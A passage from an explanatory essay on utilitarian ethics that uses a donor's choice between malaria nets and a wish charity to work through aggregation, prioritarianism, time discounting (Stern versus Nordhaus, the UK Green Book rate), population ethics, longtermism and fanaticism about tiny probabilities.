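Real creatures are unlike Nozick's utility monster because they gain much less from the hundredth apple than from the first. Nozick could stipulate that the monster's gains never diminish. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, so people who object to the monster are probably picturing an ordinary glutton. Other theories face a similar problem. A rule that helps the worst off first would give every fortune to a miserable being, even if each one improved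 its well-being only slightly.

These replies make the case less damaging, but a utilitarian still has to accept that no one is guaranteed a minimum share, and that a being with enough to gain could in principle have a claim to everything.

### Many small benefits against one life

The donor asked whether enough wishes would outweigh a life. They would if well-being adds up across people. With a neutral point of 2, saving one child is worth 120 points and a wish is worth 7, so eighteen wishes do more good. At $7,500 each, they would cost $135,000, and the nets do far more good for the money. But if a charity could grant equally good wishes for less than about $400 each, adding up well-being would imply that the donor should fund wishes and let the child die.

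Smaller benefits make this harder to accept. A headache that lowers someone's well-being by one point for an hour is a loss of 1/8,760 of a point for a year. Curing about 1.05 million such headaches is then worth as much as the child's life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example in which a technician is trapped in a television transmitter room, in agony from electric shocks, and rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the technician should be rescued however many people were watching.

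Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, answered that people already trade lives for small benefits. If a million people each drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, and each runs a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, on average one dies, yet few people think they should stay at home. An opponent can reply that these drivers risk their own lives for their own benefit, while the technician gets nothing from the match. This reply works less well for speed limits, because some pedestrians die under a limit of 30 miles an hour who would survive under a limit of 10, and each driver saves only a few minutes.

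Some philosophers add up only harms of similar seriousness, so that many lost legs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. This fits most people's reactions. But suppose a million broken fingers are worse than a thousand lost legs, and a thousand lost legs are worse than one death. If broken fingers are too minor to weigh against a death, then one death is also worse than a million broken fingers, and the ranking runs in a circle. Defenders have to explain how to choose when all three are at stake. Utilitarians avoid the circle by accepting that enough headaches outweigh a death. They say this seems wrong to people because people grasp large numbers badly.

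### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the nearest rival to adding up well-being. Prioritarians also add, but they hold that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A simple version adds the square roots of people's well-being:

| | Ann | Bob | Utilitarian total | Prioritarian total (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 |
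| Option B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.24 |
| Option C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

A utilitarian chooses A, while prioritarians choose B because, for them, Bob's gain of three points outweighs Ann's loss of four. Both rank C last. Someone who valued equality for its own sake would have to find something good about C because it is the most equal, even though it is better for nobody. Prioritarians avoid this because they care how badly off Bob is, regardless of what Ann has.

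In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults to rate the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. If moving from 2 to 3 scored 100, the median answer was 72 for moving from 5 to 6 and 49 for moving from 9 to 10. These medians give extra weight to people with lower life satisfaction, in a pattern close to the square-root rule in the table.

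A fifth of respondents said the question made no sense to them, and their answers showed almost no priority for the worse off. Those who found it clear gave the worse off more priority. More seriously, the answers may not be about moral weight at all. If respondents thought the step from 2 to 3 improved a person's life more than the step from 9 to 10, a utilitarian could agree with all their ratings.

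Giving priority to the worse off doesn't change the donor's choice. To change it, the extra weight would have to favour the wish family by a factor of about 19, but a child who dies of malaria at two has very little lifetime well-being, so if anything the weight should favour the nets.

The case for prioritarianism is weaker when only one person is involved. Suppose Bob can have a well-being of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1. The gamble has the higher expected well-being, 5 against 4.5. But the square roots average 2 for the gamble and 2.12 for the certain option, so a prioritarian who applies the square-root rule to final outcomes must choose the certain option, even though there is no one worse off to favour. If the gamble is better for Bob, this choice violates Harsanyi's unanimity assumption. A prioritarian can keep unanimity by holding that the certain 4.5 is better for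 Bob, but must then defend that degree of caution as correct for everybody, including people who would take the gamble.

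## Counting people who live later

In the donor's calculations so far, a year of life has the same value whenever it occurs. A child saved by a net in 2027 may still be alive in 2087, and may have grandchildren who live well into the next century. Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones, but a utilitarian should accept only some of their reasons for doing so.

### Why the date makes no difference

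Sidgwick held that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view", even when the interests of posterity conflict with those of people alive now. The only difference he allowed was that people are less certain how their acts will affect later generations, or whether those generations will exist.

Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child later cuts a foot on it. The cut hurts as much in a hundred years as it would tomorrow, and leaving the glass there is just as careless if the child hasn't been born yet.

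Pure time preference means counting well-being for less only because it comes later. In a 1928 paper on saving that economists still build on, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". Yet a few years earlier, in a talk to a private Cambridge society, he had remarked that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value once discounted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's convincing explanation that Ramsey was describing his own attitude to the future in the talk, but working out what a whole society should save in the paper.

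Small rates of pure time preference have large effects over long periods. With a yearly rate δ (delta), well-being in *t* years counts for e^(−δ*t*) of its full value:

| δ per year | Lives in 100 years that equal one life today | Lives in 500 years that equal one life today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1.5% | 4.5 | 1,808 |

If future well-being is discounted at 1.5% a year, someone in 1526 would have been right to save one neighbour even if 1,800 people alive in 2026 died as a result. Few people today would accept that conclusion.

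### Good reasons to discount

Economists also discount for reasons other than the date itself, such as economic growth. If people in 2060 are twice as rich as people today, an extra $100 will do them less good, just as it does less good for a rich person than a poor one now.

Risk is another reason to give future benefits less weight, because a benefit that may never arrive counts for less than an equal benefit that is certain. A flood barrier, for example, does nothing for a town that everyone has left.

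The third is opportunity cost, meaning what else the money could have done. If the donor invested the $7,500 at 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $54,000 in a century, enough for 9,000 nets at today's price instead of 1,250. A scheme that took $7,500 now and delivered 2,000 nets in 2126 would be a bad one because investing the same money could protect more children in 2126, who matter as much as children today.

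These reasons affect how much well-being a sum of money will produce and how likely it is to do so. They don't reduce the value of a later person's well-being. Problems arise when economists combine these reasons with pure time preference in a single discount rate and then apply that rate to lives.

### The Ramsey formula

The usual way to combine them comes from Ramsey's paper:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which an extra dollar of spending loses value for each year it is delayed. The rate of pure time preference is δ, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of average spending per person. When a person's spending rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η% (eta). Layard, Mayraz and Nickell's figure of 1.24 is an estimate of η.

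Suppose *g* is 2% a year, so spending doubles in about 35 years. An extra dollar at that point does half as much good as it does today if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. In general, growth multiplies the value of a dollar in *t* years by e^(−η*gt*), and pure time preference multiplies it by e^(−δ*t*). The product is e^(−(δ + η*g*)*t*), or e^(−*rt*).

Ramsey asked how much a nation should save. The opportunity cost of consuming now is the return the nation could earn by investing instead. If that return is higher than δ + η*g*, the nation should save more, and if it is lower, it should save less. At the best rate of saving, the two are equal. The simple formula leaves out risk, so economists adjust for it separately.

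Growth doesn't justify discounting well-being itself, because a point of life satisfaction is worth the same at any income. The η*g* term therefore doesn't apply to sums of WELLBYs or years of life, and the only question is whether δ should be above zero.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The choice of these numbers dominated a dispute about climate change. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern, in a review for the UK government, called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively" on a near-zero discount rate. Stern's preferred rate was 1.4%, which according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) is much lower than the rates in traditional climate models.

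The table gives both sets of numbers, using e^(−*rt*), and then swaps δ between them:

| | δ | η | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |
| Stern's η and *g*, Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $61,000 |
| Nordhaus's η and *g*, Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $17,000 |

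Stern would spend up to 60 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. Changing δ alone accounts for a factor of 4, and the other two numbers account for a factor of 15. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how rich later people will be and how much less a dollar will benefit them, and two utilitarians could disagree about these things. The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the discount rate in Nordhaus's model falls as growth slows.

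Stern's 0.1% yearly discount on future well-being stands for a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that humanity dies out, which adds up to about 10% over a century. It includes no pure time preference, because Stern thought that when people live should make no difference in itself.

Nordhaus chose numbers that fit the returns people get on investments. At 5.5%, $4,100 invested today becomes $1 million in 100 years, so anyone who spends $247,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage then seems to be wasting money that could have made later people much richer. This argument is good if somebody really invests the money and leaves it to them, but much weaker if people today would spend it on themselves. The return also depends on risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, put the yield on safe, inflation-proof British government bonds at slightly over 2%.

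The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern* also quotes a case that Nordhaus devised to make a low discount rate look ridiculous. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of the world's output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's numbers, removing the wrinkle would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion.

This happens because η is 1. The damage grows as fast as the economy, which exactly cancels the discount for growth and leaves only the 0.1% discount. Tiny losses over many centuries therefore add up at almost full value. A defender of Stern can reply that a small loss every year for a thousand years is a large loss, but the people who would pay are also much poorer than the people who would benefit. The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but thought η should be between 2 and 4. Someone who finds the wrinkle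 case absurd can follow Dasgupta and still count everyone's well-being equally.

### What economists recommend and governments do

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on which discount rate governments should use for long-term projects. The experts' recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Most did not derive their answer from the Ramsey formula. On δ itself, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%. The experts agreed much more about the rate than about the reasons for it, so the survey gives little support to any particular view of how much later people's well-being should count.

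The UK has just changed its rule. Until this autumn the Green Book used 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (an η of 1 and a *g* of 2%) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom, two of the economists behind the survey, reviewed the rate for the Treasury and recommended 3%. They reached it as follows:

1. Keep δ at 0.5%, raise η to 1.25 and lower *g* to 1.5%. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2.4%.
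2. Subtract 0.5% because there is a small chance of an economic disaster, after which extra money would be worth far more. This gives about 1.9%.
3. Compare the result with bond yields, expert opinion and other countries' rules, and settle on 2%.
4. Add 1% because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the benefits least.

They also recommended lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3%. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years now counts as £412,000 rather than £356,000.

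A utilitarian would accept most of this but object to the 0.5%, which reduces the weight of a person's well-being in 100 years to 61%. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that some accounts of welfare set δ at zero and treat fairness between generations separately, but they kept 0.5% based on expert opinion and limited evidence about what the public prefers.

The Green Book used to discount health at its own rate of 1.5%, because a year of health is not worth less to richer people. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate and instead let the money value of health rise as people get richer. If that value rises by 2% a year, the result is nearly the same.

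The United States has moved the other way, toward higher discount rates. The Biden administration set a single rate of 2% in 2023. The Trump administration revoked it and restored the 2003 rates of 3% and 7%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. Damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $138,000 today at 2%, but only about $1,150 at 7%.

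### The case for some time preference

Some economists defend pure time preference on democratic grounds, arguing that people are impatient and a government should respect what its citizens want. But discounting the well-being of people in 2126 differs from preferring to take your own holiday this year rather than next, because it is a choice made for other people, who have no vote.

Another defence of discounting is that people owe more to those close to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that parents may reasonably care more about their children than about descendants they will never meet. That may be true, but a stranger in Guinea today is no closer to the donor than one living there in 2126. Anyone who uses this argument to discount later strangers should therefore discount present ones too, and utilitarians reject both discounts.

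The most serious argument for a higher δ concerns saving. In a simple economy where investments always return 4% and there is no new technology, the best share of output to save is (1 − δ/*r*)/η. If δ is 0.1% and η is 1, people should save 97.5% of everything they produce so that their descendants can be rich. Arrow and others concluded that δ has to be higher, because nobody could reasonably be asked to save that much.

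But raising δ to 1.5% still gives a saving rate of 62.5%. Keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 gives 49%, and raising η to 3 gives 33%. Better technology would lower the rate further, because later people would be richer whether or not anyone saved for them. The high rate comes mainly from assuming that the benefit of an extra dollar falls slowly as people get richer. How much one generation may have to give up for later ones is part of the wider question of what utilitarianism demands.

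Time preference makes little difference to the donor's choice. With a neutral point of 2, the 120 points from saving a child fall to 104 at a δ of 0.5% and to 79 at 1.5%, still far more than the 7 points from the wish.

### People who exist only if one act is chosen

Large choices change who is born, although so far we have assumed that the same people will live later whatever anyone does. A person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had met a month later, or never met, somebody else would have been born instead. A new railway or a change in energy policy alters where people work and whom they marry, and after two centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

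Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country can conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, a million people in 2226 will each have a well-being of 7. If it uses them up, people alive now will be slightly better off, and a different million people in 2226 will each have a well-being of 4. Their lives are well worth living, and they would never have been born if the country had conserved. Using up the resources is therefore worse for nobody. Most people still think it is the worse choice, and the problem is to explain why.

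Utilitarians can easily say that conserving is better, because total well-being in 2226 is 7 million if the country conserves and 4 million if it doesn't, whoever is alive then. The average gives the same answer because the number of people is the same either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey's theory of saving covers only cases like this, since he took the size of the future population as given.

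Utilitarians disagree about how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. On this view, a trillion people with a well-being of 0.1 each (100 billion in total) are a better outcome than ten billion people with a well-being of 8 each (80 billion in total), even though the trillion have lives barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and it is the best-known objection to the total view.

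It is surprisingly hard to avoid the conclusion that a vast population with well-being of 0.1 each is better than ten people at 8. Adding ten people at 4 to the ten at 8 doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have good lives and their existence harms nobody. Changing everyone's well-being to 6.5 then looks like an improvement, because the total rises from 120 to 130, the average rises from 6 to 6.5, and everyone is equal. Twenty people at 6.5 therefore seem better than ten at 8. Repeating these steps with larger and larger groups leads to the vast population at 0.1.

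The average view, which ranks populations by their average well-being, blocks the first step because adding people at 4 lowers the average. But it also has unwelcome results. If there are a hundred people at 8, adding one person at −6, whose life is misery, lowers the average to 7.86, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.73. On the average view, it is therefore better to create the miserable person than the ten contented ones. The average also includes people who lived in the past, so whether a couple should have a child would depend in part on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

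On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. These views avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they leave the non-identity problem unsolved, since using up the resources is worse for no one.

Treating the addition of a child as neither good nor bad also raises a problem of consistency. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a well-being of 5, or the same child with a well-being of 7. Having no child would then be exactly as good as either of the other options. Those two options must therefore be equally good, but the child is plainly better off at 7. Some philosophers reply that having a child and having none cannot be ranked. They then have to explain how to choose between acts that cannot be ranked, which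 would include nearly all large acts.

Person-affecting theorists usually also think it wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, so they have to explain why a bad life counts against creating someone when a good life does not count in favour. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations meets all of a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds plausible, so every view has some implausible implication. In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including defenders of rival views, published a joint statement that a theory should not be ruled out just because it implies the repugnant conclusion. That seems right, though it is a reason to keep considering the total view, not to accept it.

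The views disagree about whether the donor should count the saved child's descendants. Suppose saving one child leads to one extra person in each later generation, and each life, including the child's, is worth 120 points. After five generations the descendants have added 600 points, five times as much as the child. The total view counts these 600 points as well as the child's 120, while a person-affecting view counts only the child's 120, because only the child already exists. The true number of extra people is probably lower, since parents who lose a child sometimes have another.

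### The far future

If later people count equally, and there may be very many of them, the far future could outweigh everything else. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defend this view, which they call strong longtermism, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future, and that those effects matter much more than near-term ones.

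The argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. If humanity lasted about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, with ten billion lives a century, it would have 10¹⁴ lives ahead of it. This is the smallest of the paper's three estimates. The other two, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴, allow for some chance that people settle other planets or that minds run on computers.

Greaves and MacAskill then compare several ways of spending $100. Bed nets, at about $4,000 per life, save 0.025 of a life. Their example of preventing pandemics works like this:

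1. The chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity this century is about 1 in 22,000.
2. Spending $250 billion on prevention would remove a hundredth of that chance, or about 1 in 2.2 million.
3. A gift of $100 pays for one part in 2.5 billion of the programme, so it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.
4. Multiplying by the number of future lives gives 180 million lives on the largest estimate, 180 on the middle one and 0.018 on the smallest.

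On the smallest estimate, the donor's $7,500 would save about 1.4 future lives if spent on pandemic prevention, the same number that nets would save now. On the other two estimates, pandemic prevention would save far more lives than nets. The paper also assumes that $1 billion of careful work on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, so $100 would save 100 future lives even on the smallest estimate. That assumption is a judgement not based on measurements, and the pandemic figures are not much more reliable.

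The weight given to future people depends heavily on δ, the yearly rate at which later well-being is discounted. Suppose ten billion people are alive at all times for the next million years, all equally well off. With no discounting, 99.99% of their total well-being comes more than a century from now. With discounting, that share falls to 90% if δ is 0.1%, 61% if it is 0.5%, and 22% if it is 1.5%.

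A lasting risk of extinction discounts future lives just as time preference does, but utilitarians cannot dismiss it as a bias. If humanity always faces Stern's yearly risk of 0.1%, its expected future is about 1,000 years, or 10¹¹ lives. The donor's $7,500 would then save 0.0014 future lives through pandemic prevention, a thousandth of what it would save through nets. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection. Longtermists usually answer that the risk is unusually high now and will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives this period. The largest estimates depend on that prediction, and there is little evidence for or against it.

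Preventing extinction matters more on the total view than on the others, because its main benefit is that more people exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some acts would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, for instance by preventing a dictatorship that could last for millennia. The average view gives reason to prevent such a dictatorship. A person-affecting view mostly doesn't, because different people would exist with and without it. These arguments depend on being able to tell which acts have good effects so far ahead.

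### If the future never ends

If people flourish for ever, total well-being is infinite whether or not the donor saves a child, so the formula ranks both acts equally. One solution is to compare running totals and count one future as better if it stays at least 120 points ahead of another from some date onwards. This works for the donor when the two futures are otherwise the same, but not when each future keeps overtaking the other. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of endless futures can treat all generations equally, improve whenever some generation is better off and nobody is worse off, and also give similar futures similar places. Any δ above zero makes the sum finite again, and some economists adopt one for that reason, but this doesn't show that later people matter less. Others rely on the fact that humanity will almost certainly die out one day. That isn't enough for someone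 who multiplies outcomes by their probabilities, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless good future makes the expected total infinite.

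## Choosing when the chances are known

The figure of 1.4 lives for the donor's $7,500 is an average over many gifts. If each death prevented is independent of the others, a single gift of that size has about a one-in-four chance of saving nobody, a one-in-three chance of saving one person, and a two-in-five chance of saving two or more. A donor who buys nets therefore risks doing less good than the wish would have.

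### Actual results or expected ones

The classical utilitarians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, judged an act by its actual consequences and not by the likely or foreseeable ones. On this view, which philosophers call objectivism, a donor whose nets happen to save nobody did the wrong thing. Prospectivists judge an act by what the person could reasonably expect of it, which usually means its expected well-being:

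E(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × W(*a*, *s*)

Here each *s* is a way things might be, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and W(*a*, *s*) is the total well-being if the person does *a* and things are that way. The 132 points for the nets were already an expected value, so a prospectivist holds that buying nets is right however the gift turns out.

The dominant case in this debate comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mason (2013) describes it in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

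Suppose a complete cure is worth 10 points of well-being, and drug A has a 95% chance of giving relief worth 8. John has 30 more years to live at a well-being of 6, so with a neutral point of 2, his death would lose him 120 points.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Drug B | 10 | −120 | −55 |
| Drug C | −120 | 10 | −55 |

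Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe A. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug, because one of the other two would cure John. If she chose the drug most likely to be the best, she would pick B or C and have an even chance of killing him.

The objectivist Fred Feldman still holds that the right act in such a case is the one with the best results. Peter Graham, another objectivist, argues that people who get new information think they are learning what they ought to have done all along. If a well-informed colleague told Jill that she ought to prescribe B, she would not reply that this was false because her own evidence favoured A. Mason answers that the colleague is reporting what the colleague's own evidence supports, and that Jill would naturally ask to see that evidence.

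Jackson argues that a moral theory has to guide people, and nobody can be guided by a fact they don't have. Mason is a prospectivist but thinks this argument doesn't establish prospectivism. Suppose a more careful doctor could work out from Jill's evidence which drug is safe, and Jill knows it can be worked out but can't do it herself. She then can't be guided by what a reasonable person would expect, any more than by the actual results. Mason relies instead on the reason people give for choosing A, which is that Jill shouldn't run a large risk of killing John. If that is a moral reason, then risk is morally relevant.

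A common compromise is to use "right" in two senses, one for the act that would actually turn out best and one for the act with the best expected outcome. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that B would have been the right drug, and learn from it. John can say that she did the right thing in prescribing A. Both statements are true, and an objectivist who accepts the second sense can agree that Jill should prescribe A. Only the expected sense helps somebody who still has to choose. It also fits how people blame one another, since they think a driver who speeds blindly through a junction at night has behaved badly even if he happens to meet nobody.

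### When to find out more first

Jill might be able to order a test before prescribing. The value of information is the expected well-being if she chooses after learning the result, minus the expected well-being of the best choice without it. A perfect test would let her give John the cure, raising expected well-being from 7.6 points to 10, so the test is worth 2.4 points. If the money could instead buy nets at about $57 a point, the test is worth ordering only if it costs less than about $136.

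A less accurate test may be worth nothing, because information is valuable only if some possible result would change the decision. If the test identifies the cure 90% of the time, acting on the result has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3, so Jill would ignore it and prescribe A anyway. The test becomes useful only when it is right more than about 98.2% of the time.

The donor can reason in the same way. Suppose an untested charity has a 10% chance of doing five times as much good per dollar as nets and a 90% chance of doing none. Its expected value is half that of nets, so without more evidence the donor should buy nets. But suppose a $2,000 study would show whether the charity works. The donor would have $5,500 left. If the charity worked, giving it that money would do as much good as spending $27,500 on nets. If it didn't, the donor could spend the $5,500 on nets. The expected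 result is 0.1 × $27,500 + 0.9 × $5,500 = $7,700 worth of nets, slightly more than the $7,500 the donor started with. Larger donors would gain much more from the same study, and if they publish the results, small donors can use them for free.

### Double or nothing

Maximising expected well-being can also lead to ruin. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a 2022 interview on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a follower of Bentham should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud, replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing.

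Bankman-Fried never explicitly said yes, though people often report that he did. He first checked that the two Earths could not affect each other, since otherwise a second one might not double the value. Cowen then brought up the St Petersburg paradox, a coin game whose average prize is infinite although most players win very little, and asked whether repeated play wouldn't end in "nonexistence". Bankman-Fried answered: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He didn't object to playing on, so it is fair to read his answers as a yes.

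Each round multiplies expected well-being by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. The chance that anything survives shrinks much faster:

| Rounds | Expected total (start = 1) | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.24 | about 1 in 10²⁹ |

After ten rounds the expected total is up 22%, but that total comes entirely from a 1-in-840 chance of 1,024 Earths. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, so the expected value of playing for ever is zero. Stopping after any number of rounds is better than that, but stopping one round later is always better still, so there is no best time to stop. Someone who maximises expected well-being therefore has a reason to take each bet, but also to reject the plan of taking them all.

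Real bets rarely have this structure, because extra money does less good the more there already is. A gambler can also stake only part of the pot. Someone who bet 2% of it each time at these odds would almost certainly come out ahead over a long enough run, though ten such bets raise the expected total by only 0.4%. If the donor could double the $7,500 at 51–49, taking the bet once would be reasonable, because the nets other people fund would still be there if the donor lost. The case for caution is strongest when someone stakes something that nobody else can replace.

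### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines someone with $2,000 to give. The money could buy malaria nets and save one life for certain, or it could fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be everywhere in the far future. There is a minute chance that the research would let infinitely many blissful lives exist if it received this gift, and not otherwise. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, funding the research has the higher expected value. A large enough finite number of lives gives the same result. Wilkinson defends the verdict that funding the research is better, while calling it fanatical.

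Few people at first accept that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain modest good, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this conclusion is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and cuts its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹. Each swap looks good, but by the end the person has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

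Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies that we should accept the final ticket. A timid theory implies that we should at some point turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory allows that each ticket is better than the one before it although the last is not better than the first. The total view combined with expected value is reckless about creating good lives.

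### Three ways to avoid recklessness

One way is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra well-being adds almost nothing. Suppose the value of a world with total well-being W is W ÷ (W + 100), which never reaches 1. A person can add 10 points for certain or take an even chance of adding 22 or nothing. If no other well-being exists, the certain 10 is slightly better (0.0909 against 0.0902). If the world already contains 900 points, the gamble is better (0.90108 against 0.90099). Those 900 points could belong to ancient Egyptians, so the right choice today would depend on how well they lived, as it does on the average view. A limit on badness is even less plausible, because the millionth person's agony is as bad as the first's.

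Another way is to ignore chances below some threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the person would accept the devil's first 13,808 swaps and refuse the next, although it is just as generous. Thresholds also handle shared efforts badly. A single $6 net has roughly a 1-in-900 chance of saving a life, so someone who ignored chances below 1 in 500 would call each net worthless and yet agree that 1,250 of them save 1.4 lives. Nobody proposes so high a threshold, but a lower one causes the same problem for smaller contributions. If the donor gave the $7,500 to Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic programme, the gift would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 74 trillion, while the whole programme would lower it by 1 in 2.2 million. Someone whose threshold fell between those two figures would ignore the gift's effect but count the programme's.

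The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny chances on the ground that people live only once. He argues that expected value is a good guide over a very long run of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion chance to come up. Wilkinson replies that this may be sensible for someone's own life, but how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, and some of their unlikely bets will succeed. Wilkinson also cites evidence that people judge small chances badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

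The third way is risk aversion, but a moderate amount doesn't solve the problem. If the dying person values the square root of the number of years, each swap still multiplies the value by about 3.16 and the probability by 0.999, so each swap still raises the expected value. Risk aversion would stop the swaps only if it were strong enough to bring back a ceiling on value or to give the smallest chances no weight.

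Many donors want to avoid a different risk, that their own gift will achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Mustafa, who can give $1,000 to nets or deworming and thinks each has an even chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance of achieving nothing falls to about 25%. But he thinks nets are slightly better on average, so splitting lowers the expected good.

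Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with caring about the people affected. In their example, a coin toss decides how well the world goes (the 22 here stands for any number slightly above 20):

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Option A adds 10 points whatever happens, and option B adds either nothing or 22. Someone cautious enough about their own contribution chooses A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 20 or 10, and B with an even chance of 22 or 10, so B is better for the world.

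The attitude also fails when several people share it. Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both play safe, they save four lives and cause two small harms, whereas if both gamble, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm. The donor, too, should ask which gift leaves the world better, and send all $7,500 to nets.

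### Is fanaticism the least bad option?

Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an example about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism prefers a small sure gain to a tiny chance of a vast one, but is extremely uncertain how much well-being that civilisation contained. The sure gain helps the world's total well-being reach any given level only if the total would otherwise fall just short. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, that is less likely than the long shot paying off. The long shot then gives a better chance of reaching every level, so it must be the better choice. Yet the person knows that years of archaeology would make them prefer the sure gain again, whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

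Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind this argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas are inconsistent with fanaticism, though narrower versions of them still support it. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of the argument against Russell. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues for a middle position, that a person may reasonably prefer either the sure thing or the long shot.

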